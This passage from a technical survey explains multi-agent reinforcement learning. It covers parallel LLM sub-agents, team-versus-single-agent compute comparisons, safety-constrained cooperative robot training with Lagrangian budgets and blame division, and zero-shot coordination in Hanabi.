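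Moonshot also limited the number of steps in a way that favours dividing work evenly. When several sub-agents run at once, only the longest run counts towards the limit. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to split 52 steps of work between three sub-agents. If they need 10, 12 and 30 steps, 31 steps count towards the limit, but if they need 17, 17 and 18, only 19 do. Starting a fourth sub-agent helps only if it shortens the longest run.

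On searches that require many separate pieces of information, the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of required items found with the share of answers that are correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The sub-agents work in parallel, so the shorter time doesn't show that the system used less computation.

*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, shows that running more agents at once does not necessarily save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. To save time, an orchestrator also has to avoid duplicated work and unnecessary waiting.

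### What OpenAI has said about shared training

Zhang found in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had described products in which several agents work in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they trained models to coordinate. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later said in interviews, summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. The models have tools for messaging each other, and the training encourages them to achieve objectives together.

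Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their work, and they seemed biased toward working by themselves. He attributed the later progress mainly to more general and powerful models. He did not say how OpenAI rewards the individual agents or whether it uses any of the credit methods described above.

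In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost.

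### Teams and single agents with equal compute

A team usually generates more text than one agent, so a team's higher score may come from the extra computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared teams and single agents with the same number of reasoning tokens, the small units of text that models generate. Single agents consistently did as well as teams or better on questions that require linking several facts.

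Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If one agent reads a document and sends another a summary, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document did. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read therefore loses no information, while a team may lose some at each handover.

Real models do not use long texts perfectly, so teams may do better. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that Tran and Kiela tested four models and five team designs. Structured teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input, because dividing the work helped them find the relevant parts. Teams also helped weaker models more, and debate was the strongest team design overall. The study covered only text-based reasoning by models from 2025 or earlier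 that were not trained as a team, so its results may not apply to newer models that have learned to coordinate.

According to Understanding AI, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, on a longer task, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time, so the additional agents in that test mostly made the work faster.

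Toby Ord of Oxford University estimated how much faster a team of agents works than a single agent, using a model that economists apply to human teams. In the model's usual form, n agents work $n^\lambda$ times as fast as one. Ord put λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so 100 agents would work about 10 to 25 times as fast as one but use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours for the same work.

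There is also some evidence that teams can do things a single agent can't. In September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley reported that teams scored higher than a single agent on certain benchmarks, even when the single agent had ample time and resources. Only a team finished one of the tasks. The benefit was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress, which Tran and Kiela's question-answering tests did not measure.

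## Robots carrying a payload under one safety budget

The teams in the earlier cases only had a reward to raise. Robots that carry a load together also have a cost to keep down, such as collisions with walls or people. A constrained cooperative game adds this cost to the usual model. Each joint action produces a team reward and a team cost, and the agents have to solve

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

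where $J_R$ is the expected team return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the safety budget.

A designer could simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but would have to guess the right price. If the price is too low, the robots accept collisions to save time, and if it is too high, they may refuse to move. Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training. They call it the multiplier, λ, and look for

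$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* why this has the same solution as the original problem. If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough λ makes its score as low as you like, so it can't be the best choice. If a policy stays within the budget, its score is lowest at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward.

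In practice, training alternates between two steps. The agents improve their policies at the current price, and then the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 10 collisions per episode, the team has been averaging 14, and the step size η is 0.05. Each update then raises λ by 0.2. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that adds 3 to the reward and causes 4 more collisions is still worth taking, because 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. It stops being worth taking once λ passes 0.75.

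For any fixed λ, the reward minus λ times the cost is itself a team reward. The cost therefore poses the same credit problem as the reward, because the robots know the team's total cost but not whose actions caused it.

### One budget per agent or one for the team

Gu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving each agent its own safety cost and limit. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so other agents can affect it only by changing later states. In their example, a car that runs a red light may not immediately cause another car to endanger pedestrians, but the traffic it creates can do so later.

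They proposed two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that update the agents one after another using the advantage decomposition described with COMA. MACPO searches for the best update that keeps the agent's estimated cost within its limit. If approximation errors push the policy over the limit, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses Lagrange multipliers and PPO's clipping, which is simpler and takes less computation.

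Gu and colleagues proved that updates in an idealised version of MACPO never lower the expected return and always keep every agent's expected cost within its limit. The proof assumes a safe starting policy and exact advantages. The practical algorithms use the same kinds of approximation as HATRPO and HAPPO, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts acted as separate agents and had to avoid dangerous areas. Both brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while unconstrained methods kept violating the limits. But both earned less reward than the unconstrained method HAPPO, which scored highest on every task.

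Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue that safety is a property of the whole cooperative team, because one collision between two agents can make everyone fail. They compared individual limits with a single team limit. With individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its cost from local information. With a team limit, the agents share one multiplier and one cost estimate based on everyone's information.

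For a fair comparison, each individual limit is set to the team limit divided by the number of agents. Suppose ten rovers have a team cost limit of 20, which gives each an individual limit of 2. If one rover has to cross a crowded area and incurs a cost of 5 while the other nine incur 1 each, the total is only 14, but the first rover has broken its individual limit. Any set of policies that meets all the individual limits also meets the team limit, but the reverse is not true. The team limit therefore allows more ways to divide the risky work.

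The experiments included teams of six, eight and ten rovers, in which three or four had to observe a site at the same time. Both versions had about half the cost of unconstrained MAPPO for a similar reward, and the team limit did better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew. The difference was not significant in keep-away and predator-prey, two games against a learning opponent. The form of the budget may not explain the whole gain with rovers, because the team version's cost estimate also used more information. That estimate becomes harder to learn in large teams, since its input grows with every agent.

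Aydeniz and colleagues also found that a constraint can stop agents from exploring. In some tasks, agents trained with earlier constrained methods stood still to avoid collisions and never learned to do the job. Both new versions therefore give agents a bonus for observations that have been rare in the current episode.

### How equal blame can stop the load

A team safety budget limits the robots as a group but gives all of them the same penalty. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when three robots push a heavy package past obstacles. When the package is about to hit an obstacle, one robot should push it sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If the algorithm penalises all three equally, including the two that were moving the load forward, the robots' corrections conflict and the team gets stuck.

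When all the robots are blamed equally for the team's cost, separate gradient learners still follow its true gradient on average, as they do with a shared reward. But the signal is noisy, and the robots can avoid collisions by keeping the package still. If the collision penalty rises before they have learned to steer, they can easily settle into stopping, a local optimum much like the safe branch in the matching game.

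SafeDiSTL tries to give each robot a penalty that reflects its influence on the violation. It starts from a formal statement of the constraint in signal temporal logic, such as "the package always keeps its distance from the obstacles". The logic also assigns each episode a number called the robustness, which is the smallest safety margin at any time in the episode and is negative if the team broke the rule. The episode's cost is the size of the worst violation.

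To learn from this cost, the algorithm has to know when it arose. It therefore charges the team only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far:

| Time step | Violation (cm) | Worst so far (cm) | Increase charged (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The increases add up to 4, the worst violation of the episode. The next step is to divide each increase, $\Delta c_t$, between the N robots:

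$$z_{i,t} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\rVert, \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad \tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$

The sensitivity $z_{i,t}$ measures how much a small change in robot i's action at step t would change the robustness of the whole episode. The algorithm computes it by working backwards through the simulated physics, so it includes delayed effects. The algorithm uses a smoothed robustness, $\tilde\rho$, because the exact minimum depends only on the worst moment. The weights $w_{i,t}$ turn the sensitivities into shares.

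Suppose the three robots' sensitivities at step 3 are 6, 3 and 1. Their shares of the 2 cm increase are then 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying each share by 2 and by the number of robots gives costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. If the blame were split equally, each robot's cost would be 2. The average is 2 either way, so weighting the blame by sensitivity doesn't change the total. Each robot's cost critic then carries the signal back to the earlier decisions that led to the violation.

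The multiplier still uses the undivided cost because the budget limits the team's total cost. If the budget in this example were 1 and the third robot adjusted its own multiplier using its share of 0.6, it would lower the multiplier even though the team was well over budget. Using the undivided cost also prevents errors in the shares from changing whether the team counts as safe. Robots may also have individual limits, such as a minimum distance from a wall, and SafeDiSTL gives these separate critics and multipliers.

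The division has two weaknesses. Sensitivity measures only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot that is pushing the package away from an obstacle can receive as much blame as one pushing it closer. The weights also determine only how strongly each robot reacts to a violation, so the robot still has to find out by trial which change reduces the violation.

The second weakness is that dividing the cost can bias the update, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A difference reward subtracts a term that the agent can't influence, but a robot may be able to influence its share of the blame. The robot can then lower its own cost by shifting blame to the others instead of making the team safer. The Shapley value's fixed total misled the redundant rovers in a similar way.

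### What dividing the blame achieved

Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times and tested every trained team from 500 starting positions. They counted an episode as a safe success if the package reached the goal and never came too close to an obstacle. These are the percentages with one obstacle:

| Method | Reached the goal | Kept its distance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
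| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| Equal blame, basic multiplier update | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 |
| Equal blame, adaptive multiplier update | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

The equal-blame rows are the most informative comparison because those teams used the same cost as SafeDiSTL and also shared one policy network. They kept the package safe in about three-quarters of episodes but hardly ever delivered it, which fits the deadlock explanation. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO also gave each robot its own network and counted a cost for every step of a violation, whereas SafeDiSTL counted one only for new maximums.

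Dividing the blame got the robots moving again, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL had a safe success rate of 16.2%, against 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, the rates were 3.5% and 2.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. SafeDiSTL's robots also kept their distance in only 17.4% of the three-obstacle episodes, compared with 62% to 71% for the teams with equal blame.

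In a second task, four agents had to pass through two gaps between obstacles without losing their communication links. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 43.9%, against 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.8% for MAPPO. The two constrained methods stayed connected about equally often, so SafeDiSTL's advantage came from reaching the goal more often. Variants of SafeDiSTL that blamed all agents equally had safe success rates of at most 12%. MAPPO-Lagrangian did much better without dividing the blame, so the details of an algorithm can matter as much as its credit assignment.

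The third task was traffic control. Six outer regions each limited how many vehicles could enter a shared central region, which was supposed to hold no more than about 8,786. The table gives each method's results as a percentage of unconstrained MAPPO's.

| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4 | 0.3 |
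| Equal blame, basic multiplier update | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| Equal blame, adaptive multiplier update | 100.2 | 100.0 |

SafeDiSTL completed at least 50% more trips than the two older constrained methods, but equal blame with the basic update did even better. Dividing the blame therefore doesn't explain the gain in traffic. Charging only for new maximums is a more likely reason, because equal blame with a charge for every step completed only 38.8% as many trips as MAPPO. The last row shows how sensitive these methods are to the multiplier's update rule, since changing it made the limit completely ineffective.

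The difference between the tasks makes sense. Equal blame is adequate when the centre is too full, because every region should respond in roughly the same way, by letting fewer vehicles in. But the robots pushing the package have to respond to the same violation in different ways.

SafeDiSTL also needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to provide when objects often touch. The alternative is to change each action slightly and rerun the simulation. In the package task, three robots each choose two force components at each of 500 steps, so one episode could require up to 3,000 extra runs, although only the steps where the cost rose would need them. Zheng and colleagues did not test the method on real robots.

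### Dividing the budget instead of the blame

*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted cost before each update, whereas SafeDiSTL divides the blame after a violation. In the paper's task, two four-legged robots carry a rigid object fixed to both their backs, so neither can turn or stop without affecting the other.

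The learned policies choose how fast each robot should walk and turn, and an existing controller moves the legs. The team earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. It incurs a cost when a robot touches an obstacle, and a smaller one when the robots try to walk in opposite directions along the object.

The robots update one after the other in random order, and the advantage decomposition splits the expected change in team cost into one part for each robot. These parts add up to the estimated change for the team, so a limit on each is enough to limit the total. If the team's limit is 10 and its current cost is 7, the next update may add 3. The algorithm could allow robot a to add 2 and robot b to add 1:

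$$c_a + c_b = d, \qquad d = u - J_C(\pi),$$

where u is the team's limit and d is the part it has not yet used. Each robot has its own multiplier, which rises when the robot exceeds its share.

A robot with a larger share of the safety budget can change its policy more boldly and may take the lead, while the other becomes more cautious. Lei and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to search for the split that gives the best combination of team reward and team cost, rather than fixing these roles in advance. This method builds a statistical model of how well each split is likely to work, then tries the one with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. They use only recent results because the effect of a split changes as the robots learn.

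Lei and colleagues tested the trained robots in simulation at a gate 1.5 metres wide, from 30 random starting positions. They counted runs that did not reach the goal as taking 35 seconds.

| Method | Collisions (%) | Reached the goal (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO with a fixed penalty | 90.0 | 10.0 | – |
| HAPPO with a fixed penalty | 83.3 | 16.7 | – |
| MACPO with a searched split | 0.0 | 6.7 | 32.0 |
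| Equal split | 6.7 | 53.3 | 26.8 |
| Searched split | 0.0 | 100.0 | 18.3 |

The last two rows suggest that searching for the split matters a lot in this task. Robots with equal shares often wandered in front of the gate. But a searched split was not enough by itself, since MACPO also used one and its robots almost never got through the gate. With fixed penalties, the robots kept hitting obstacles instead, although a different choice of penalty might have worked better.

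The researchers then tested two real Go2 robots carrying an object 1.2 metres long. The robots started side by side, then moved into single file to pass through a gate only 1.2 metres wide. They also got through a corridor with a corner and an area with scattered obstacles. The robots got their positions from a motion-capture system, which would not normally be available outside a laboratory. These tests were demonstrations, without success rates or comparisons.

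With two robots, the search is over a single number, because one robot's share determines the other's. Each additional robot would add another number, and the best split would still change as the policies did.

### When no price leads to the best safe policies

These methods all rely on a penalty for budget use to keep the team within budget. This is well founded for a single agent. If some policy stays strictly within the budget, then under standard conditions the best reward within the budget equals the best score at the right penalty, a property called strong duality. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small game that strong duality can fail for a team.

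Two agents each choose their first or second action, and their expected cost may not exceed 1/2.

| | B chooses first | B chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses first** | Reward 3, cost 0 | Reward 2, cost 0 |
| **A chooses second** | Reward 2, cost 0 | Reward 4, cost 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B choose their second action. If they choose separately, the expected reward is

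$$3(1-p)(1-q) + 2(1-p)q + 2p(1-q) + 4pq = 3 - p - q + 3pq,$$

and the expected cost is pq. The best they can do is to use the whole budget, so that pq = 1/2, and keep p + q as small as possible. This gives p = q = √½, or about 0.71, and a reward of about 3.09.

They can do better with a shared coin. If both choose their first action on heads and their second on tails, they never mismatch, and they get an average reward of 3.5 at an average cost of exactly 1/2. Separate agents had the same limitation in the example of vodka with pickles, but maximising return alone never requires randomness. A budget can make randomness necessary, and then it matters whether the agents share it.

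Now add a multiplier. The team's score is

$$3 - p - q + 3pq + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - pq\right).$$

If both agents choose their first action, the score is 3 + λ/2. If both choose their second, it is 4 − λ/2. When λ is below 1, the second option is best and has a cost of 1, so the algorithm raises λ. When λ is above 1, the first option is best and has a cost of 0, so the algorithm lowers λ. At λ = 1 both options score 3.5, so even the right λ does not determine which one the agents should choose. The first leaves the budget unused, and the second costs twice as much as allowed. If training stops while the agents are choosing their second action, the algorithm returns the unsafe policy.

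The best separate policies are not the best response at any price. They use exactly the permitted cost, so they score 3.09 at every price, while the better of the two fixed choices scores at least 3.5. Small gradient steps don't solve this either. At a price of about 1.59 and p = q = 0.71, neither agent gains by changing its probability alone, but both gain if they raise or lower their probabilities together, so any small disturbance of that kind tends to grow.

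One possible fix is to save policies throughout training and pick one at random for each episode. If half the saved policies choose the first action and half the second, the average reward reaches 3.5, but only if both agents pick the same saved policy. If they pick independently, then p = q = 1/2 and the average reward is 2.75.

Alatur and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. The agents start from safe policies, and in each round one of them switches to a better policy that keeps the team within budget. They prove that this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy while keeping the team within budget. In the small game, agents that start with their first actions keep them and earn 3, because a change by either one would lower the reward to 2. The method avoids the unsafe policy but can stop at a poor safe one, as learners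 in the climbing game do when they settle for 7.

### Shared randomness and strong duality

A published theorem appears to contradict this example. In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) state that strong duality holds for cooperative teams with partial information, finitely many actions and suitably bounded costs. They repeat the result in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) and use it to justify a learning method with multipliers. Both papers explicitly assume that each agent randomises independently.

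The small game fits this description. It has a single decision, but adding steps with no reward or cost turns it into a longer problem. Strong duality would then require separate policies to reach 3.5, which they can't, so the theorem can't be correct for this class of policies.

The problem is a step in the proof that requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The shared coin produces a half-and-half mixture of "both choose first" and "both choose second". Independent agents can't produce this mixture, so their set of joint policies is not convex in the required sense.

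The example is consistent with a later paper by the same researchers, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025), which states that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation across the team. They also prove that once agents can randomise jointly over complete sets of policies, letting them randomise separately as well adds nothing, so it is enough to draw one set of deterministic policies at the start and follow it.

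This makes the fix fairly easy to implement. Robots can store the same list of random numbers before they leave the laboratory and use the next one at the start of each task. They don't need to communicate while they work, and each still acts on its own observations. But a standard multiplier method with separate policies doesn't learn to use such a list unless the designer provides it as an input.

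### An average limit and a limit on every run

The shared coin also shows that a budget on average cost may guarantee little about a single run. The team's average cost is 1/2, exactly as required, but the cost is 1 in half of its runs. If a cost of 1 stands for a collision, the team is within budget even though it has a collision in half of its runs.

An average limit does give some protection when the cost is never negative. If the average is at most d, the cost can reach k or more in at most a fraction d/k of episodes. For instance, when the worst violation in an episode averages 1 cm, no more than 10% of episodes can have a violation of 10 cm or more. Only a budget of zero makes the probability of a violation zero, and a learned policy rarely meets that limit exactly.

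Researchers therefore often report how many runs break the limit as well as the average cost. In the package task with one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's robots came too close in 18% of episodes. A short test can miss a sizeable risk. The quadrupeds had no collisions in 30 simulated trials, but a team with a true collision rate of 9% would get the same result about 6% of the time.

A guarantee for every run needs a different kind of argument, based on what can physically happen. *SafeDiSTL* gives a small example in its navigation task, where agents lose contact at 3.5 metres but must stay within 3.325 metres of each other along the links that connect the team. The distance between a pair can change by at most 0.06 metres between two checks, so a team that passes every check must have stayed in contact for the whole run. This doesn't ensure that the learned policies will pass the checks.

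Other methods replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one just before the robot acts. Lei and colleagues object that these methods don't teach the policy to be safe, and that frequent corrections can take the robot far from its intended behavior.

The average at the end of training also leaves out the harm done while the agents were learning. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) reports this separately. Its method lets agents send each other short warnings when they predict danger, and it deliberately tolerates more violations early in training. On a set of simulated movement tasks, the average return from policies within budget was about 7% higher than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. But at the worst point in training, the average cost was 231, compared with 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. On a second set of tasks, where agents had to reach several goals in a shared space, no method was within budget when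 training ended. Early violations do no damage in a simulator, but they could if robots keep learning after deployment.

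## Hanabi: partners trained separately for the same goal

The robots that carried a payload together had also trained together, but a deployed agent may have to work with partners from another training run or another company. Researchers usually test this with the card game Hanabi, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*.

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack earns the team a point, for a maximum of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding cards or completing stacks. The team loses a life when someone plays a card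 out of order, and the third such mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

A team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Bard and colleagues calculate that this is too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs to play. Good players therefore also infer information from which hint a partner chooses. If a partner uses a hint to point out a single red card, that card is probably playable now.

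### How a hint gets its meaning

Players can work out that meaning from the rules, but other meanings hold only because a partner has learned them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card, though "red" would have worked just as well. Once the partner responds this way fairly often, the hint raises the score, and training reinforces both the hint and the response.

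Suppose a team uses each of the five colours to stand for a different one of five card positions, leaving aside the rule that players can only hint at colours in their partner's hand. There are 120 equally good ways to do this. Two teams that each pick one at random will, on average, agree on the meaning of only one colour.

Better credit assignment would not prevent this. Within each team the hint really does help, so it deserves its credit. The agents have not settled for a poor joint action either, as they did in the climbing game. The problem appears only when researchers swap partners between training runs. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the joint policies from two runs of a two-player game. Their cross-play score is

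$$XP(\pi,\pi') = \tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2') + J(\pi_1',\pi_2)\big],$$

while the self-play score of the first run is $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$.

### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and always earn 1. But an agent from another run has probably settled on a different one, so agents from different runs earn 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If everyone chose the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9 with any partner, but training for the highest team reward leads agents away from it.

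Other-Play changes the training objective to

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine identical levers. An agent that relies on one of them then meets its partner there only one time in nine, so it learns to choose the tenth. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so each agent trains with its own random recolouring of the cards. One agent's "blue" may reach the other as "red", and neither colour can come to stand for the leftmost card.

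Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing method, SAD, with and without an extra task in which agents predict whether their cards are playable. They trained twelve agents with each version, using four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
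| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents shared a goal and played almost perfectly with their training partners, but scored about a tenth as much with separately trained SAD agents. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised cross-play scores with almost no loss in self-play. Shuffling only prevents agents from giving different colours different meanings, so some conventions remained. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

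Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, counting the cards played before a team ran out of lives.

### The best cross-play scores

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the agent one level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps Other-Play but learns approximate symmetries for it.

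A simpler method has since given better results. Many policy-gradient algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied its effect in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They illustrate it with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions:

| | First | Second | Third |
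|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separately trained pairs settle on either the first or the second action, so they earn 2 with their own partners but average 0 with partners from other runs. With a large enough bonus, neither action becomes likely enough to turn into a convention, and the third action becomes the most likely. Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus exceeds some threshold, learners that follow the exact gradient reach the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. After training, each agent takes its most likely action. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every history and action, so it does not cover neural networks.

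They then trained independent PPO agents on Hanabi with a bonus of either 0.01 or a larger value (0.05 for two to four players, 0.08 for five). In cross-play, every player came from a different run.

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Larger bonus, self-play | Larger bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
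| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

These appear to be the best published cross-play scores. The previous best for two players was 24.30, and some decks make a perfect 25 impossible, so there is little room for improvement. The larger-bonus agents in the table used a different network from the small-bonus agents, but they still scored between 21.27 and 24.45 when given the same one. Each result comes from only four or five runs.

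The method fails when a good plan needs reliable partners. In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up some points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Agents that train together use the light as a code and earn 10, but partners with opposite codes lose 10. If showing the animal takes away 3 points, that plan safely earns 7, and agents learn it when the bonus is high. If it takes away 8, the plan still earns 2, more than ending the game does. But a bonus high enough to prevent a code also makes Bob guess too randomly for Alice to risk the 8 points, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that agents hardly learned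 to play.

Cross-play between runs of one program may also overstate how well separately written programs would coordinate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the network and training settings of Other-Play in Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these variations had little effect. However, one team wrote all the versions and discarded half of them because of weak self-play.

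### What the remedies assume about partners

Other-Play assumes that every designer uses it. If the partner has settled on one of the nine full-pay levers, choosing the tenth earns nothing.

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, on the assumption that future partners will resemble some of them. This can fail in the lever game. Suppose an agent trains with nine partners, each committed to a different full-pay lever. It earns 1/9 on average from any of those levers and nothing from the tenth, so it never learns to choose the tenth, which would suit other careful strangers. Hu and colleagues tried training populations of agents on Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores. Work on this approach continues in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), which tests each of its main Hanabi agents with 40 partners that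 had no special training for playing with strangers.

Ad hoc teamwork assumes the least about partners, who may have learned by any method, so the agent has to adapt to them. To do this, it needs enough time to observe them or data about similar partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from more than 147,000 games. Other researchers can develop agents using the 3,079 games they released and test those agents with the stand-ins. All the games came from a website whose players follow one family of written conventions, so a good score with the stand-ins would not show that an agent can play with humans in general.

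### Language models and "natural" conventions

Language models know many human conventions, which could help them coordinate with strangers. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal deducts 5 points. Showing it still guarantees a score of 5, but many models used the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model treated its own code as the natural one.

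GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It showed the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Newer models were not consistently better, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which can change with the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

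Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short text telling them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With this text, the models consistently showed the animal. But in games where partners had to build a convention as they played, the text led them to keep choosing the safe option. Developers would also have to agree on the text beforehand.

### Is the benchmark at fault?

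In July 2025, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues argued in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that brittle conventions reveal a fault in the benchmark. In their test game, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The team reward is the share of correct predictions, and each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. Agents with memory scored 9.97, and agents that received no observations still scored 8.94 because the team could settle on a fixed pattern. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed preset cycles, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.57 respectively.

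They also trained new agents with two such partners from the start, and the cycles began at a random point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to predict their partners, but agents without observations did not. The same networks could therefore learn to track a partner when the task required it.

This is good evidence about the prediction game, but it doesn't explain the Hanabi results. Tessera and colleagues found that their Hanabi agents' actions depended strongly on their observations, but Forkel and colleagues' two-player agents, trained with the same algorithm and the same small entropy bonus, scored only 15.45 in cross-play. An agent can pay close attention to a partner's hints and still interpret them by a private code. A benchmark meant to discourage such codes also has to test agents with new partners.

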